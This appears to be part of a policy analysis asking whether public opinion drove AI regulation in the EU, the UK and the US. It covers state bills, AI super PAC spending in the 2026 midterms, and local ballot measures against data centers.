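The EU began drafting AI rules before most people had much reason to think about AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the EU "scrambled to modify" the proposal to cover chatbots when they became popular. Companies and some governments pushed back. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of the most general models to regulate themselves. The European Parliament approved the final act in March 2024 by 523 votes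 to 46.

The EU proposed its AI law before the public learned about chatbots, so that learning can't have caused the proposal, though it may have influenced the amendments. Since then, the EU has both loosened and tightened its plans. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply in August 2026. The amendments that followed also banned nudifier apps. The EU published guidelines on AI transparency just before the August deadline.

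In the UK, by contrast, the Conservative government decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators instead of passing a general AI law. Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and repeated this intention after taking office that July. But in September 2026, a parliamentary committee still found the country's rules patchy.

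In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, British and German respondents had the same pattern of preferences, including a strong preference for safety over innovation. Yet Germany is subject to one of the world's most comprehensive AI laws, and the UK has no general AI law. The survey took place after the EU adopted its law, so the law could have influenced German answers, but it can't explain why Britons gave similar ones. The difference in law must come mostly from something other than public preferences, such as the EU's habit of regulating whole markets or the UK's hope of attracting AI companies after leaving the EU.

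### Congruence and responsiveness, case by case

| Measure | What the majority wanted | What happened | Match | Sign that opinion influenced the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The bill, when the question gave both sides | Vetoed | No | Supporters cited polls, and the governor didn't |
| SB 53 | Stronger rules than these | Signed | Partly | None; the governor credited experts |
| RAISE Act | Probably stronger rules than these | Signed after a rewrite | Partly | None; the sponsors cited experts |
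| SB 243 | To protect children | Signed, but a stricter bill vetoed | Partly | Indirect at most; lawsuits came first |
| Colorado's AI Act | Unclear | Delayed, then narrowed | Unclear | None |
| Moratorium on state laws | No moratorium | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Yes | Plausible, but state officials also objected |
| Bills in Congress, December 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | Not law | No | Some lawmakers cite voters |
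| EU AI Act | Probably regulation | Passed | Probably | None for the original proposal |
| UK | Safety over innovation | No general AI law | No | None |

Different causes seem to matter at different stages. Incidents and lawsuits help explain when lawmakers act, as with SB 243 and the Kill Switch Act. Experts shaped the form of SB 53, and New York then borrowed it. Lobbying is the most likely reason that so many bills got weaker before becoming law, since business groups asked for many of the changes and there is no sign that voters did.

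Public opinion could still have had effects that this kind of comparison would miss. If most voters had opposed regulation, Wiener might not have tried again after the veto, and companies might have felt able to oppose every bill instead of negotiating over the details. A steady majority can keep an issue on the legislative agenda without deciding what any particular law contains. But that majority already existed in 2024, and it doesn't show that teaching more people about AI would have changed any of these laws.

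## Elections and local votes on AI in 2026

A lawmaker who ignores polls about AI may still fear losing an election over it. That fear can affect legislation even if most voters don't care much about AI, as long as a few would switch their vote in a close race, or politicians think they would.

The midterms of November 3, 2026 were the first US elections in which AI was a visible issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note the law firm published two weeks later, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44.

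### What the candidates campaigned on

Candidates from both parties talked about jobs lost to AI, rising utility bills that people blame on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding the industry to account. It cites estimates of about $60 million in spending, or roughly $440,000 per race. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran just two ads that mentioned Big Tech.

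The most common theme was that technology companies and data centers raise the cost of living or buy favors in Washington. A few ads were about the technology itself. One in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?*

Tech Oversight argues that a theme chosen by more than 130 campaigns must work, because campaigns pay for polls and message tests before they buy ads. But the campaigns didn't all choose it independently. In almost half of the key battlegrounds, the Democrats' House campaign committee had publicly suggested messages about AI and data centers for its allies to use. Many of these messages attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Such a message can also test well with people who dislike tax breaks and know very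 little about AI.

### Did AI decide votes?

Very few voters named AI as their main concern. In an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena that let people answer in their own words, less than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

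Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority of voters called data centers a top issue. This probably differs from the results on voters' most important issue because people can call many things a top issue but name only one as the most important.

A small group of voters can still matter. Hashim and colleagues quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups for AI safety, saying that politics is "about stitching together intense voters". But if 0.5% of voters based their vote on AI alone, and all of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would change by 1 percentage point, which would decide only very close races.

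AI could also have influenced people who gave other reasons for their vote. Someone who blames a data center for a high electricity bill may tell a pollster that the economy matters most. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an analysis that first appeared in The Conversation, takes this view. In a Hart Research poll for the campaign group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). But that advantage doesn't show that anyone voted because of data centers, and a party that has just won by this much probably leads on many issues. There doesn't yet seem to be an academic estimate of how many votes AI changed.

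### An election can change AI policy without being about AI

Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January.

Both can be right, because voters who were angry about prices or the conflict with Iran still elected a Congress that is keener to regulate AI. Hashim gives several reasons to expect a law:

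- Democrats have called AI a priority and now need fewer Republican votes.
- Republicans may be readier to defy President Trump after such a heavy defeat.
- Members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's campaign groups, whose money bought little.
- AI companies may soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new majority.

Only the third has much to do with how voters feel about AI, and even that depends on how politicians interpret a few races. If a strong law passes in 2027, it may match what most voters want without being a result of public learning about AI.

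The bill is also far from certain to become law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 55 seats Democrats would need five Republican votes. (Hashim, writing the morning after, assumed 56 seats and four Republicans.) If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house. With every member voting, Democrats would be 12 votes short in the Senate and 34 short in the House.

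### What the campaign groups bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates, spent most of the AI money:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors.
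- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its organizations, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A higher figure of $250 million also includes the cryptocurrency industry.

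The Intercept found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026)). Bores lost the primary. By Stan's figures, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him.

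One advantage of a primary as a test is that both candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing between parties can't explain the result. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Although the industry's network defeated a candidate it disliked, voters didn't have to choose between more and less regulation.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Backing candidates who are almost certain to win can earn their gratitude and makes the donor's record look better, but that record is very weak evidence about voters.

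The competitive races are more interesting. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists twelve that news organizations had called by the next morning. AI groups had spent money in nine of them:

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4–5 million for the Republican, mostly from Leading the Future | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
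| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against the Republican; $977,000 from another pro-regulation group for the Democrat in his primary | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for the Republican in her primary; $612,000 from a pro-regulation group against her later | Democrat |
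| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for the Republican in his primary | Republican |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |

The Republican lost in eight of the nine races, so party alone would have predicted most of the results. The Republican backed by the safety groups in Alabama was among the losers, although Hashim says the groups "won big". Leading the Future entered only one competitive general-election race, in South Carolina. The Democrat there, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", which may have helped her, but it's impossible to tell how much from one race in a landslide.

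To estimate the effect of campaigning on AI, we could compare how much each district moved toward the Democrats since the last election:

Effect = average swing where Democrats campaigned on AI − average swing elsewhere

*In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million ad buy in four swing House races as a test of AI anxiety, but four races are too few to separate the effect of the ads from other influences on the vote. Suppose the swing was 9 points in districts with the ads and 8 points in the others. The ads could have caused the 1-point difference, or campaigns could have run them where voters were already angrier about prices. The best solution would be to choose at random which districts get the ads.

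### Votes on data centers

Local ballot measures avoid many of these problems because voters decide on one subject and parties aren't involved. Unless they are advisory, these measures can also turn public opinion into law without a legislature having to introduce a bill or schedule a vote.

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia counted 41 measures, of which the side opposing development won 40. Some examples, including one from Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*:

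| Place | What was on the ballot | Vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings of farmland and other rural land for data centers | About 80% |
| Ashville, Ohio | The village's deal for two data centers and a gas plant | About 80% |
| Morgan County, Illinois | A countywide vote on restricting data centers | 88% |
| Alhambra, California | Locking in the city's ban | 83%, with ballots still uncounted |
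| Maine, seven measures | Moratoriums and pauses | 74% on average |
| Edgewater, Florida | Putting a ban in the city charter | A large majority |
| Harwood, North Dakota | An independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects | About 25% |

Voters almost always sided against data centers, however the choices were worded. In 13 measures, a "yes" meant allowing data centers, and "no" won every time. In the other 34, a "yes" meant restricting them, and "yes" won 33 times. A tendency to agree, or to vote no when unsure, would not produce this pattern.

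Naming data centers on the ballot may have mattered more. The restrictive side averaged 76% in measures that named them and 64% in the nine that didn't. But more than a third of that gap comes from Harwood, a small town where only 430 people voted and the restrictive side got 25%. Without Harwood, the average for the other eight measures is 69%.

These places may not represent the country, since a measure often reaches the ballot because opponents have organized. In Wilmington, residents collected signatures after the city council rezoned about 546 acres in February. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but residents still voted to overturn the rezonings. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in its exit polls opposed data centers in their community, so the opposition is not limited to towns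 with a measure.

### Were people voting about AI?

Voters seem to have based their decisions mostly on how data centers affect the places where they live. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, describes concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting over these issues for years. Lundry calls it an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see.

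The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys support this. Opposition to local data centers rose in 2026, but demand for AI regulation did not clearly rise. If people had turned against data centers because they had learned that AI was dangerous, we would expect both to have risen.

People may still have learned about the environmental effects of running AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports a September poll that found Americans more concerned about AI's environmental impact than a year earlier. Environmental harm was also the harm that made British readers most willing to act in Social Change Lab's trial. This kind of public understanding probably affected local law, but it is very different from understanding what AI systems can do, and it leads to different laws.

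General unease about AI could also have added to the opposition. At a *Newsweek* event, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

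Comparing votes on data centers with votes on warehouses or factories that use similar amounts of land and power could help separate these motives. If data centers did much worse, AI itself would be a likely reason. The closest example is Harwood, where people voted against stricter review of industrial projects in general, but a single vote in such a small town is weak evidence.

### Officials who lost, and what the winners do next

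The local measures overturned officials' decisions but did not remove the officials. The most prominent defeats of incumbents were in statewide races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and in Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers" (Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026)). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. All three states are major locations for data centers and had long had Republican governors.

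It is unclear whether data centers caused Abbott and Husted to lose. Democrats also won in places where data centers were a minor issue, and Husted lost despite more than $64 million from the cryptocurrency industry, so his race was about more than AI.

Politicians may draw that conclusion anyway, and their belief could affect policy even if it's wrong. Some winners encouraged this belief on election night. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects several victory speeches, including one in which Brown said, "I do not work for data centers." But speeches are easy to make, and a party that has just won has every reason to say that voters endorsed its whole program.

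Lawmakers' actions will be more informative, especially those of members who kept their seats. A law that passes because Democrats replaced Republicans would reflect a change in who votes in Congress. If Republicans who opposed AI regulation in 2026 support it in 2027, fear of voters becomes a much better explanation, particularly if their areas voted against data centers. Even then, we would have to rule out other causes, such as another serious incident.

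Governors offer a quicker test. Hinojosa can push for the moratorium she promised or accept a compromise once developers and unions complain. The pressure to compromise will be strong, because Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity.

In Congress, investigations will probably come before laws. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects AI and data centers to feature prominently in these investigations, but names affordability, federal power and civil liberties, alleged corruption, and national security as the main drivers. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, report that Hakeem Jeffries, in line to become Speaker, promised in late November to investigate the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce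 Department for malfeasance and abuse of power. Such an inquiry could last months without addressing the safety of AI models.

The journalist Casey Newton compares the situation with social media after the 2016 election. Politicians talked for years about regulating it, but Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. Newton also points out that AI companies can respond to a local ban by building elsewhere.
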